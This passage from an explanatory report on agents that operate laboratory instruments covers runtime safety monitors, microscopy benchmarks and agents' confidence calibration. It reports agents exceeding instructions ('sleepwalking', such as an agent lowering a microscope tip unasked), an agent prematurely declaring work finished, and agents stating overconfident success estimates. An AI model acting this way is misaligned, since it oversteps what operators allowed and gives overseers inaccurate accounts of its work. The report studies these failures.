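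The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to the 1990s. It pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Engineers identify the safe states and, within them, a smaller recovery region. *Certified Control* (2021) defines this region as the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. A monitor has to switch from the complex controller to the simple one before the system leaves that region.

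Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that a variant works even if the backup controller is unreliable too. A decision module always holds a stored plan that it has already checked. For the drone, this could be to brake and then hover. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a complete plan that begins with that command.
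3. The module works out where the plan would lead. If the system would stay safe throughout and could then remain safe indefinitely, the module stores the new plan. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module keeps the rest.

The proof is short. The system begins with a safe plan. After it carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still safe from the new position, and the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. The system therefore has a safe plan at every step, whatever the two controllers propose. In a simulation, 15 F-16s controlled by neural networks crossed a circle, and two of them collided. With the decision module added, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

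The theorem requires a safe plan at the start and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe one. To check plans correctly, the module needs an accurate model of how the system moves, including the effect of disturbances such as wind. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

The module also needs an accurate position for the system. Suppose the drone's range sensor shows 20 meters when the wall is 12 meters away. The module accepts a speed of 12 meters per second because the drone would stop in 18 meters, and the drone flies into the wall. The proof is valid, but it relies on a false position. Zheng and colleagues point out more broadly that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system's interface reveals the relevant physical state. The interface doesn't show a hidden state such as damp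 in a sensor.

A module could satisfy the safety theorem by rejecting every new plan, but then the drone would never take off. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the main controller keeps full control when its commands always leave a way to stay safe and when the backup controller and module find a safe plan whenever one exists.

Real systems sometimes override harmless commands. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that a Simplex system's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can certify the recovery region. They try to increase that freedom by calculating the region during operation and choosing among several backup controllers.

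Unnecessary interventions can undermine safety if people respond by turning the system off. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. During its development, one pilot indicated that pilots would probably switch it off after a single needless pull-up.

### Within every limit but 20 percent too thick

Penkov and colleagues judged their agent's mirrors separately from its commands. Each X-ray mirror was a stack of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. The target thickness was 6.85 nanometers per pair, and a mirror with the wrong pair thickness reflects the wrong wavelength at a given angle. The researchers measured how strongly each finished mirror reflected X-rays at different angles and calculated the pair thickness from the peaks. Before making any mirrors, they decided that a mirror would pass if this thickness was within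 3 percent of the target. People entered the measurements in a part of the laboratory notebook that the agent couldn't change.

| Recipe | Average thickness of a pair | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the laboratory's records, first mirror | 8.254 nm | 20.5% |
| Same recipe, second mirror | 8.191 nm | 19.6% |
| After the agent's first correction | 6.695 nm | 2.26% |
| After its second correction | 6.796 nm | 0.79% |

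The control software had checked the recipe for the first two mirrors and given no warnings. The agent had calculated the deposition times correctly from the rates it was given, but carbon was building up about 30 percent faster than the records indicated. Only measuring the mirrors revealed this. Given the results, the agent corrected the recipe well. The researchers planned to make a mirror from a new human-written recipe for comparison but never did. Four mirrors from one machine are also too few to estimate a success rate.

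Two other failures passed every check. In one, the machine completed a full run with an empty holder, because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and no sensor detects whether it is there. In the other, the ruthenium layer under the stack came out about 13 nanometers thick instead of 19.7.

The Duke gate has the same limitation by design. Wang and colleagues restricted it to hardware limits so that they could verify what it does, but a script that takes the wrong approach can still satisfy every limit on voltage and power. When their agent tried to cancel magnetic interference from power lines, it repeatedly declared the job finished when a different approach would have done better. Operators had to redirect it, and they also found faults in its curve fitting that would have exaggerated the improvement.

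### Who sets the limits

The Duke gate takes its limits from a file that the laboratory's staff write, and it can't detect wrong numbers in that file. The file may also omit a necessary limit. For example, when several laser channels feed a single beam, their combined power may be too high even if each channel is within its own limit. The gate catches this only if someone has added a limit for the total.

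The description of the equipment can be wrong too. Before the mirror experiments began, Penkov found that the machine's configuration file had the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped. A recipe that called for argon would have opened the nitrogen valve, and the safety software could not have detected the error. Earlier practice runs on an emulator, a software imitation of the machine, hadn't revealed the mistake because the emulator used the same file.

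Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a driver layer previewed in August 2026, is meant to make such descriptions easier to produce. It gives every device the same basic commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. Users describe the device in ordinary language, either by writing the description themselves or by letting an agent interview them. They can include facts that the device's code may not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives a robot arm's speed and angles as examples of such limits.

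This could save laboratories weeks of work, but a safety limit may then come from what a user remembers during a conversation. If the user gets it wrong, the driver could enforce the wrong limit even if it works as designed. Anthropic plans to develop safety evaluations with its partners during the preview, before it makes the standard open source.

The standard also lets an agent turn what it learns into fixed scripts. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked a camera to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it could write a program that aligned the laser without further reasoning. Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech found that foam in their protein samples was causing errors, and had to guide Claude to recognize these errors as physical failures instead of software bugs.

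## Controlled tests of agents that run instruments

Penkov and colleagues' agent sent only permitted commands, but its first two mirrors were 20 percent too thick. Researchers use controlled tests to measure how often an agent gets such work right. They give it tasks with known answers and count its successes.

### Knowing about a microscope and running one

An atomic force microscope moves a sharp tip across a surface and records how the tiny beam holding the tip bends. It can detect steps one atom high, but lowering the tip carelessly can ruin it. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) introduced AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks for agents to carry out on a real microscope. Of these, 56 were basic, such as setting the width of an image, and 44 combined several steps, such as capturing an image and calculating the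 roughness of the surface.

The researchers ran every task three times with each of four language models. They checked the microscope's software and the agent's logs, and gave one point for a fully correct result and half a point for a partly correct one.

| Model | Success rate | Most common error (share of all trials) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | Faulty code (21.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% | Giving the task to the wrong agent (28.3%) |
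| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.3% | Faulty code (32%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.8% | Faulty code (32%) |

All four models are long out of date, so these percentages don't show how well current agents perform. The ways the models failed are still instructive.

Claude had beaten the other models in earlier question-answering tests on materials science. On AFMBench, it nearly matched GPT-4o at tasks that required only the microscope's documentation, such as changing a setting. But the system had two specialist agents, one for running the microscope and one for analyzing data, and Claude repeatedly gave work to the wrong one. Question-answering tests on materials science don't measure the ability to choose the right agent. Claude did no better when the researchers repeated ten of the tasks with different connecting software, so they attributed the problem to the model.

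Agents sometimes did more than they were told, which the researchers call "sleepwalking". GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 5.7 percent of trials, or about 17 of 300. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the log of a run in which the user asked the agent only to change the cantilever type in the software. The agent made the change, then brought the tip down to the surface and scanned it. The team's main safeguard was to withhold the documentation for critical operations such as laser alignment, but they classed moving the tip as a general operation. A command gate that checks each command against a limit would probably have allowed the tip movement too, since approaching a surface is normal use.

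Small changes in wording also affected the results. The researchers gave GPT-4o five versions of a request to measure friction at increasing tip pressures and plot the results. It completed the experiment when the request was detailed or divided into numbered steps, but ran the wrong experiment when the request was short. It finished only part of the work when the request left out the phrases "NEED HELP" and "FINAL ANSWER" or had them in lower case. The software used these exact phrases, in capitals, as signals to pass work from one agent to another.

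This is weak evidence about wording in general, because the researchers report one outcome per version and the versions didn't all ask for the same pressures. But it does show that a benchmark score applies to a particular combination of model, software and instructions.

### Known tests and new tests

A laboratory can't test every possible combination, so it would help to predict which ones will work. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tried to do this for X-ray microscopes, which scan an object from many angles to reconstruct its interior. Johnson and Abshire both work for Zeiss, which makes the microscopes.

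They recorded 1,949 runs of 105 configurations on 53 tests. A configuration is one set of design choices, including the language model, the number of agents and how much reference material the agents can retrieve. Some tests required a single action, such as moving one axis, and others required a complete workflow, from setting up the microscope to analyzing the images and shutting down safely. A run passed only if it met every condition for its test, which could include a correct number, the expected tool calls, the right files, and limits on time and the number of calls.

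Johnson and Abshire then trained a random forest, a type of statistical model, to predict whether a given configuration would pass a given test. They scored it by ROC-AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen passing run a higher score than a randomly chosen failing run, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of passes from failures gives 1.

To check a predictor fairly, researchers hold back some data during training and test it on those data. Johnson and Abshire did this in two ways:

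| Data held back | What the predictor could learn from | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All runs of some configurations | Other configurations' results on the same tests | 0.78 |
| All runs of some tests | Results on other tests only | 0.55 |

A predictor can reach a ROC-AUC of about 0.78 without learning anything about agents. In an invented example, half of all runs are on easy tests, which every configuration passes 90 percent of the time, and half are on hard tests, which every configuration passes 40 percent of the time. A predictor that has only memorized which tests are easy gets a ROC-AUC of 0.77. It has no information about new tests, so its ROC-AUC on them falls to 0.5.

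Something similar seems to have happened in the Zeiss study. Which test was run predicted success best, ahead of the language model and the number of agents. Excluding the tests that almost every configuration passed made little difference to the 0.55.

Which data to hold back depends on the decision. If the town wants to predict how a new version of its drone agent will do on the same kind of air survey, it should hold back configurations. If it wants to use the agent for a new job, such as tracing a gas leak, it should hold back whole tasks, and the 0.78 is irrelevant to that decision.

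The 0.55 means that the recorded design choices barely helped to predict which runs would pass an unfamiliar test, not that agents fail at new tasks. The predictor also had no information about the new test, such as how many tools it required or whether the agent had to write code. Johnson and Abshire suggest adding this information.

They also gave agents five new tasks on a real microscope. The sample was a plastic cube about 29 millimeters wide. To pass, an agent had to measure two of the cube's dimensions to within 1 millimeter and the third to within 2, choose an exposure between 4.75 and 5.25 seconds, and find exactly five internal defects wider than 1 millimeter. The reference values came from calipers, known positions and expert judgment.

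Agents completed the whole workflow in some runs. Counting defects was the least reliable step because the agent wrote new image analysis code each time. Moving the instrument and calculating its geometry were more reliable because tested software did the calculations. But the researchers repeated each task only three times, and even three successes out of three are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

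The larger data set has weaknesses too. Not every configuration ran on every test, and the models and software changed during the study. Many of the runs used a simulator. Simulators are common because they are fast and can't damage anything. *LabOSBench* (2026), for example, tests agents on web simulations of instruments such as electron microscopes. A simulator can test whether an agent uses the controls in the right order, but not how it handles faults that the simulator leaves out.

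### One agent or several

The two microscope studies disagree about whether several cooperating agents work better than one. Mandal and colleagues compared the two designs on ten AFMBench tasks, with three trials each. GPT-4o scored 70 percent with several agents and 58 percent with one, while the other models' scores differed little between designs. They concluded that several agents perform significantly better than one, and suggested that dividing the tools among agents prevents the confusion a single agent has between tools with similar names.

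Thirty trials per design are too few for that conclusion. Even if all the trials were independent, the 95 percent margin on the 12-point difference would be about 24 points either way. Three trials of the same task are probably not independent, so the true margin is likely wider.

Johnson and Abshire compared systems of one, two and three agents on 15 tests, using five newer models. One- and two-agent systems had similar pass rates, but a single agent used up to 10,000 fewer tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) per test. Adding a third agent did not consistently improve results. In a later comparison on all 53 tests and the five new tasks, a single agent with a heavily trimmed database of reference documents did best. A single agent with no database did about as well on the 53 tests.

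Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. In the Zeiss study, two-agent systems more often failed by exceeding limits on time or calls, whereas single agents more often failed by skipping a tool call that the test expected. A run that failed in either way could still have produced a correct measurement. AFMBench recorded speed separately and didn't fail an agent for being slow.

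*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents across 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Teams did up to 81 percent better than single agents on a financial task that divided easily into parts, and up to 70 percent worse on planning tasks whose steps depended on one another. Teams stopped helping when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, and they did worse on tasks that required many tools.

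By that rule, GPT-4o should not have gained from working in a team on AFMBench, because it scored 58 percent alone. But none of the benchmarks Kim and colleagues used involved a scientific instrument, and their statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance.

Extra computation is another possible explanation for the AFMBench result. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions with several linked steps when both could use the same number of reasoning tokens. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that a single agent needs less computation, so the team of agents in their test may have done better because it used more. On this evidence, a laboratory should start with one agent and add others only if the team does better on the laboratory's own tasks with the same amount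 of computation.

### When more reasoning helps

Giving one agent more time to reason can also help or harm, depending on the task. Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*. Their sensor was a diamond defect in which a nitrogen atom sits beside an empty site in the crystal. The defect glows under a laser and dims when microwaves match its resonance frequency. Magnetic fields shift that frequency, so the defect can measure them.

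The researchers first let an agent based on GPT-5.5 run three projects on real equipment, each lasting 6 to 22 hours. The agent had to find a defect aligned with the magnetic field, measure how long the defect's quantum state lasted, and look for signs of nearby carbon-13 atoms. It completed two projects without further help. In one of these, it noticed a weak signal that might have come from carbon-13 and checked it with a different kind of measurement that nobody had requested.

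In the third project, the agent missed a possible calibration error until a person suggested it. In one measurement, the agent sets the microwaves a known distance from resonance, such as 1.5 megahertz, and the signal should then oscillate at that rate. If the calibrated resonance frequency is wrong by 0.5 megahertz, the signal oscillates at 1 or 2 megahertz instead. The agent had taken the lowest measured point as the resonance frequency without fitting a curve to the data. It had applied too broadly a warning in its notes that a successful fit doesn't prove that a resonance exists.

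Isogawa and colleagues turned this project into a benchmark. They took the records from five moments, each just after a measurement, and asked an agent to analyze the new data and recommend the next step. The instructions didn't mention calibration. A response passed only if it specifically proposed that the frequency calibration might be off. The researchers tested three models at four levels of reasoning effort, with 20 runs per moment for each combination, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table gives the number of passes out of 100 for each model and effort level.

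| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Medium | 13 | 17 | 42 |
| High | 17 | 21 | 55 |
| Highest | 20 | 34 | 49 |

More reasoning generally helped, and GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 55 to 49 is small enough to be chance. But none of the 240 runs passed at the fourth moment. Many responses correctly stated that the signal moved when the agent changed the microwave setting, but none attributed the remaining gap to calibration.

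All 1,200 runs concern one possible mistake in one project, so the pass rates don't measure how well agents find calibration errors in general. The benchmark also has no case in which the calibration was sound, so an agent that blamed calibration every time would have scored 100.

The second benchmark did penalize false suspicions. It used 96 microwave scans, 24 with a resonance and 72 without. The researchers knew which were which because each defect's orientation determined whether its resonance fell within the scanned range. Agents judged each scan three times under three sets of instructions. The table shows how often agents reported a resonance in an empty scan, at the lowest and highest reasoning effort.

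| Instructions | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and microwave settings only | 1.4% → 16.7% | 14.8% → 53.2% | 26.9% → 45.4% |
| Facts about the equipment added | 1.4% → 8.3% | 6.9% → 6.5% | 9.3% → 2.3% |
| Facts and a required calculation of the expected signal | 3.2% → 0.9% | 3.7% → 0.5% | 0.9% → 0.5% |

When agents had only the data and settings, more reasoning led to more false detections. When they had to calculate the expected signal, the false detection rate never exceeded 3.7 percent for any model at any level of reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still found every real resonance under these instructions, so the agents didn't achieve the low rate by refusing to report resonances.

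The two benchmarks' results are compatible. An agent that reasons for longer probably considers more explanations. The first benchmark rewarded agents for mentioning the right explanation, whatever else they suggested, and the second penalized them for accepting a wrong one.

### Why a predicted signal is a test

Each scan had 21 points, and random noise made some lower than others. If each point in an empty scan independently has a 5 percent chance of being low enough to look interesting, the chance of at least one such point is 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66 percent. An agent can then explain why a real resonance might look so faint, perhaps because the equipment drifted or took too few readings. These explanations would fit almost any data because they don't specify how deep or wide the dip should be.

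In this equipment, a full resonance dims the light by about 22 percent, and the expected shape of the dip can be calculated from the strength and length of the microwave pulse. A 10 percent dip at a single point therefore counts against a resonance, because it doesn't match the prediction.

The air-quality agent faces the same choice. It can attribute a reading of 58 micrograms to queueing traffic, but it could have explained 45 or 75 the same way. If it first calculates from a traffic count that the queue should raise the level from 30 to about 35, a reading of 58 contradicts that explanation and gives the agent a reason to look for another source or a damp sensor.

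In the diamond projects, the agent's instructions required it to write down the expected signal and the criteria for interpreting it before requesting a measurement. This was stricter than the benchmark, where the agent already had the data when it made its calculation.

Agents usually didn't do the calculation unless instructed to. GPT-5.5 could use Python under all three sets of instructions. At each effort level, it used Python to analyze the numbers in at least 262 of 288 runs when the instructions required a calculation, but in no more than 81 when they didn't.

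At the highest effort, most of the improvement came from the facts about the equipment, which alone cut GPT-5.5's false detections from 53.2 to 6.5 percent. Adding the calculation cut them to 0.5 percent. When GPT-5.5 received all 96 scans at once, it made few errors even without the added facts, and the calculation gave no consistent advantage. The other scans may have shown it what an empty one looks like.

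The researchers later found that a simple rule would have done even better. Counting every dip of at least 13.2 percent as a resonance classified all 96 scans correctly. The deepest dip in an empty scan was 12.7 percent, and the shallowest real resonance was 15.4 percent. Because they tested this threshold after seeing the data, it might fail on new scans. Still, the result supports their advice to turn checks that work into fixed software tools, which the agent can choose to use instead of reinventing them.

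In *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*, Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) divided the work in a similar way on a microscope that maps electrical polarization. Agents decided what evidence was needed, and conventional software calculated the results and chose the exact coordinates. When the researchers repeated the agents' image analysis, the agents usually chose the same physical features, such as the distance to a boundary between regions, but often wrote different code to map them, so the maps varied from run to run. The fixed software that processed the local measurements always produced the same numbers from the same file.

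### What a pass rate supports

Johnson and Abshire conclude that their benchmark is useful for checking whether an agent is ready for defined tasks, comparing designs on those tasks, diagnosing failures, and checking that updates haven't broken anything. The town could run the same set of tests after every change to its drone agent. If every version so far has passed a test, the test can't show which of them is best, but it can still reveal that a new version can no longer land the drone.

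A pass rate is an average over a particular mix of tests, just as coverage is an average over a mix of sites. An agent that passes 95 percent of simple tests and 30 percent of long workflows would score 79 percent on a benchmark with 40 simple tests and 13 long ones. In a laboratory whose tasks are split evenly between the two kinds, it would succeed 62.5 percent of the time, even if the tests represent each kind perfectly. A buyer therefore needs separate results for each kind of task.

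Evaluations should also record different kinds of failure separately. An agent fails the Zeiss test if it measures the wrong length, but also if it measures the right length with an unexpected tool. Johnson and Abshire recommend reporting scientific correctness, adherence to the expected steps, and efficiency separately. Even then, a pass rate doesn't show whether the agent can tell which of its answers are wrong.

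To compare systems fairly, Johnson and Abshire propose standard samples with known dimensions and defects, like the test objects hospitals use to check scanners. The town could run a similar test outdoors by releasing a measured amount of harmless tracer gas at a point unknown to the agent, then checking whether the drone finds the source. This would test the agent in real wind, but only on its ability to find that kind of source.

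## How well agents' stated confidence matches their results

A pass rate describes an agent's work as a whole, but the town's officer must decide whether to trust each report or send out the reference van. The agent can help by stating how likely each report is to be right. For an estimate such as 58 micrograms, it can give an error band, which the town checks by measuring coverage. For a claim that is either right or wrong, such as "the bus depot is the source", it can give a probability, which the town checks by measuring confidence calibration.

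In most tests published in 2026, agents were far too confident. Several methods can make their average confidence match their results, but getting an agent to identify the reports that are wrong is harder.

### Ten reports from the drone

Suppose the agent names a pollution source in each of ten reports, and the town later finds out which were right. The agent stated 90 percent confidence in five reports, three of which were right, and 60 percent in the other five, two of which were right.

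A reliability diagram plots an agent's stated confidence against the share of its claims that were right. In this one, the agent was right on 60 percent of the claims it made with 90 percent confidence, and on 40 percent of those it made with 60 percent confidence. Both points lie below the diagonal, where a calibrated agent's points would fall, so the agent is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It sorts the reports into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

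ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.25

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the report was right and 0 if it was wrong:

(3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.305

Lower is better for both. Ten reports are too few to assess calibration reliably. If five reports each state 90 percent confidence, the share that are correct can be 80 or 100 percent but not 90, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would show a gap.

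### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to give right reports higher confidence than wrong ones. ROC-AUC measures it from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, the same scale used for the Zeiss predictor. An agent can be good at calibration and bad at discrimination, or the reverse. Two more invented agents, each also right in five of its ten reports, show this.

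| What the agent states | ECE | Brier score | ROC-AUC | Errors found by checking the five least confident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five reports (three right), 60% on five (two right) | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| 50% on every report | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 of 5 on average |
| 95% on the five right reports, 85% on the five wrong ones | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |

The second agent always states its average success rate. It has perfect calibration and the best Brier score of the three, but its confidence is the same for every report, so it can't help the officer choose which ones to check. Hathidara (2026) makes the same point in general terms in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* If an agent succeeds at a rate p and always states p, its ECE is near zero and its Brier score is p(1 − p), which is very low when success is rare.

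The third agent has the worst calibration but is the most useful, and the town can easily correct its reports. Once past cases show that a report of "85 percent" means the agent is wrong, the officer can read it that way. Rescaling the reports without changing their order leaves the ROC-AUC unchanged, so it can't help the second agent.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that models stated nearly the same confidence in their first diagnosis for all 318 cases, whether or not dermatologists found the case difficult. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss the cases that dermatologists were unsure about.

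### Estimates before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 programming tasks, which on average required changing 107 lines of code in four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the work began, the second agent could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. In another version, the researchers told the reviewer to look for faults before giving its estimate.

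| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ROC-AUC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| ROC-AUC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| ROC-AUC after looking for faults | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

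Gemini's agents succeeded 22 percent of the time, but its reviewers predicted a 77 percent success rate. Seeing the finished work didn't make any model better at telling successes from failures, perhaps because a plausible change reassures the reviewer. The differences in ROC-AUC, which measures this ability, could be due to chance because each model had only 22 to 35 successes.

Agents usually lowered their estimates of success as they worked, but by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, while its ROC-AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. The average passed the true success rate of 27 percent on the way down, so someone who checked only the average at that point would have thought the agent well calibrated.

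Asking the models to look for faults reduced overconfidence in all three, at about twice the cost per review. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered estimates equally for good and bad changes. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling the ordinary reviewer's estimates to fit known results worked much better for that model, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. With Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for bad changes, as they should in a useful check, but this difference could be due to chance.

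A second opinion from another model helped little. In 87 percent of tasks, all three models agreed beforehand on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

Newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that models routinely state 90 to 100 percent confidence but are right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that range, while Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. In *VIALS* (2026), a test of how well models interpret visual material from the life sciences, models' high-confidence answers were right at most 30 percent of the time.

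### How uncertainty builds up over many steps

If a task has ten steps that must all go right, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, the agent succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. An agent that states 95 percent confidence at every step is therefore well calibrated for each step, but that figure is far too high as an estimate of its chance of completing the task.

A survey by Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, describes this with a sum:

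total uncertainty = uncertainty about the request + the sum over all steps of (uncertainty about the action + uncertainty about what comes back)

Each term can be an entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, calculated given what has happened so far. Methods designed for single answers usually estimate only one term, the uncertainty about an answer to a given question. In the drone example, they leave out the uncertainty about what the officer meant by "worst air" and about what the sensor will return at the next site.

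Adding up the terms is also flawed, because the total can only grow with each step, while the agent's doubt about the answer can shrink. For example, if the agent can't tell whether pollution comes from the depot or the ring road, a reading taken upwind of the depot may show which it is. Oh and colleagues therefore want methods that account for what an action reveals as well as how errors carry forward. Most existing methods just average the steps or take the worst one.

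The single-answer methods also run into practical trouble:

- Some use the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, but many leading models don't provide them.
- Others ask the same question many times and compare the answers. With an agent, this means repeating the whole task, and a second drone flight would meet different air.
- Asking the agent for its confidence is cheap, but no theory supports the number, and it becomes less reliable as the record of the task grows.

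On simulated customer service tasks, word probabilities and stated confidence predicted which runs would succeed with ROC-AUCs between 0.47 and 0.69. Few tests could help improve these estimates, since only four of the 44 agent benchmarks in the survey score every step.

A single confidence value doesn't show why an agent is unsure. An agent measuring street pollution may be unsure because several streets look equally polluted, in which case it should measure more, or because its instructions don't name a pollutant, in which case it should ask which one to measure. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report these two kinds of uncertainty separately. On simulated household tasks, half of which left out necessary details, their combined score for asking when needed and only when needed was 73 percent higher than with a single confidence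 value.

The timing of the estimate matters too. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks, mostly on the web. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty had an average ROC-AUC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached an ROC-AUC of 0.85. It was still inflated, averaging 65 percent with an ECE of 0.34, so these agents resembled the third agent in the invented example.

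Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On one set of tasks, 87 percent of runs changed direction at least once, so early confidence often referred to a line of search that the agent later dropped. On command-line tasks, where early actions change files and limit what the agent can do later, confidence halfway through was more informative, with ROC-AUCs of 0.66 to 0.78. A drone falls somewhere between the two, because it can drop a theory about the depot but can't recover the battery charge or the morning air conditions it used to test that theory.

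The final ROC-AUC of 0.85 is much higher than any in the programming study, possibly because the tasks differ. An agent that finds a page matching every detail of a question has good evidence that its answer is right, but a code change can look correct and still fail. A drone's claim about a pollution source seems more like the code change.

### Three repairs published in 2026

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a separate calibrator on records of past runs, without changing the agent. The calibrator describes each run with 48 numbers based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. These include measures of how the probabilities varied within a step and changed between steps, as well as their values at the start and end. A simple regression then estimates the run's chance of success from the 48 numbers.

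Hathidara trained the agent itself to state, at every step, its chance of eventually succeeding. The agent's reward depends on how close that number is to the final outcome.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the model's internal activity. One method tracks how much this activity changes from step to step, and the other looks at its state just after the model writes out an action.

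| Repair | Tasks | Gain | Result on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrator trained on whole runs (Zhang and colleagues) | Eight sets of questions, reasoning problems and tool-use tasks | On very hard questions, ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03 and ROC-AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.64 | Good between similar sets of questions, but ECE reached 0.50 in the worst case |
| Training on eventual outcomes (Hathidara) | Text games and a simulated web shop | In a live household game, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and early ROC-AUC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 | No test without retraining |
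| Signals from internal activity (Mammen and colleagues) | Command-line, database and Python tasks | Best ROC-AUC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and task | No test |

In the first row, calibration improved greatly and discrimination only slightly. Most of the improvement on the very hard questions probably came from the calibrator learning that agents usually fail at them. On another set of difficult science questions, ROC-AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.71, so the calibrator can also improve discrimination.

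Zhang and colleagues' worst transfer result came from training a calibrator on multiple-choice questions and applying it to very hard questions. Its expected calibration error was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for a calibrator trained on the hard questions themselves, but the ROC-AUC was about 0.645 for both. The transferred calibrator therefore ranked the runs equally well but got the overall level of confidence wrong. The researchers attribute this to a difference in reasoning style, though a lower success rate on the hard questions would have the same effect. In either case, a modest number of known results from the new task might be enough to correct the level.

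Hathidara's results also look better on calibration than on discrimination. Only 5.7 percent of all steps in the household game belonged to successful runs, so an agent that always stated 5.7 percent would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. They improved mainly at recognizing, from the first step, which tasks they would fail. They got no better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, except for some improvement early in a second game. A drone agent with the same skill could tell that windy mornings are difficult, but not whether a particular flight on a windy morning had gone wrong.

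Mammen and colleagues found a case of good calibration with almost no discrimination. On one model's Python tasks, rescaled word probabilities had an ECE of 0.002, the lowest in the study, but a ROC-AUC of only 0.52. The method based on the model's state at each action had a worse ECE, 0.04, but a ROC-AUC of 0.78. An officer choosing which reports to check should prefer the second method. Few buyers could compute its score themselves, because, as Matsnev points out, most commercial services don't give access to a model's internal activity. The company that runs the model would have to provide the score.

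### From software tasks to physical measurement

None of these repairs has been shown to work on an agent that operates an instrument. Kaddour and colleagues and Mammen and colleagues used only programming and database tasks. The other studies used questions, web research, text games and simulated customers or shops. The skin and life-science images came from the physical world, but the models interpreted them without controlling how they were taken.

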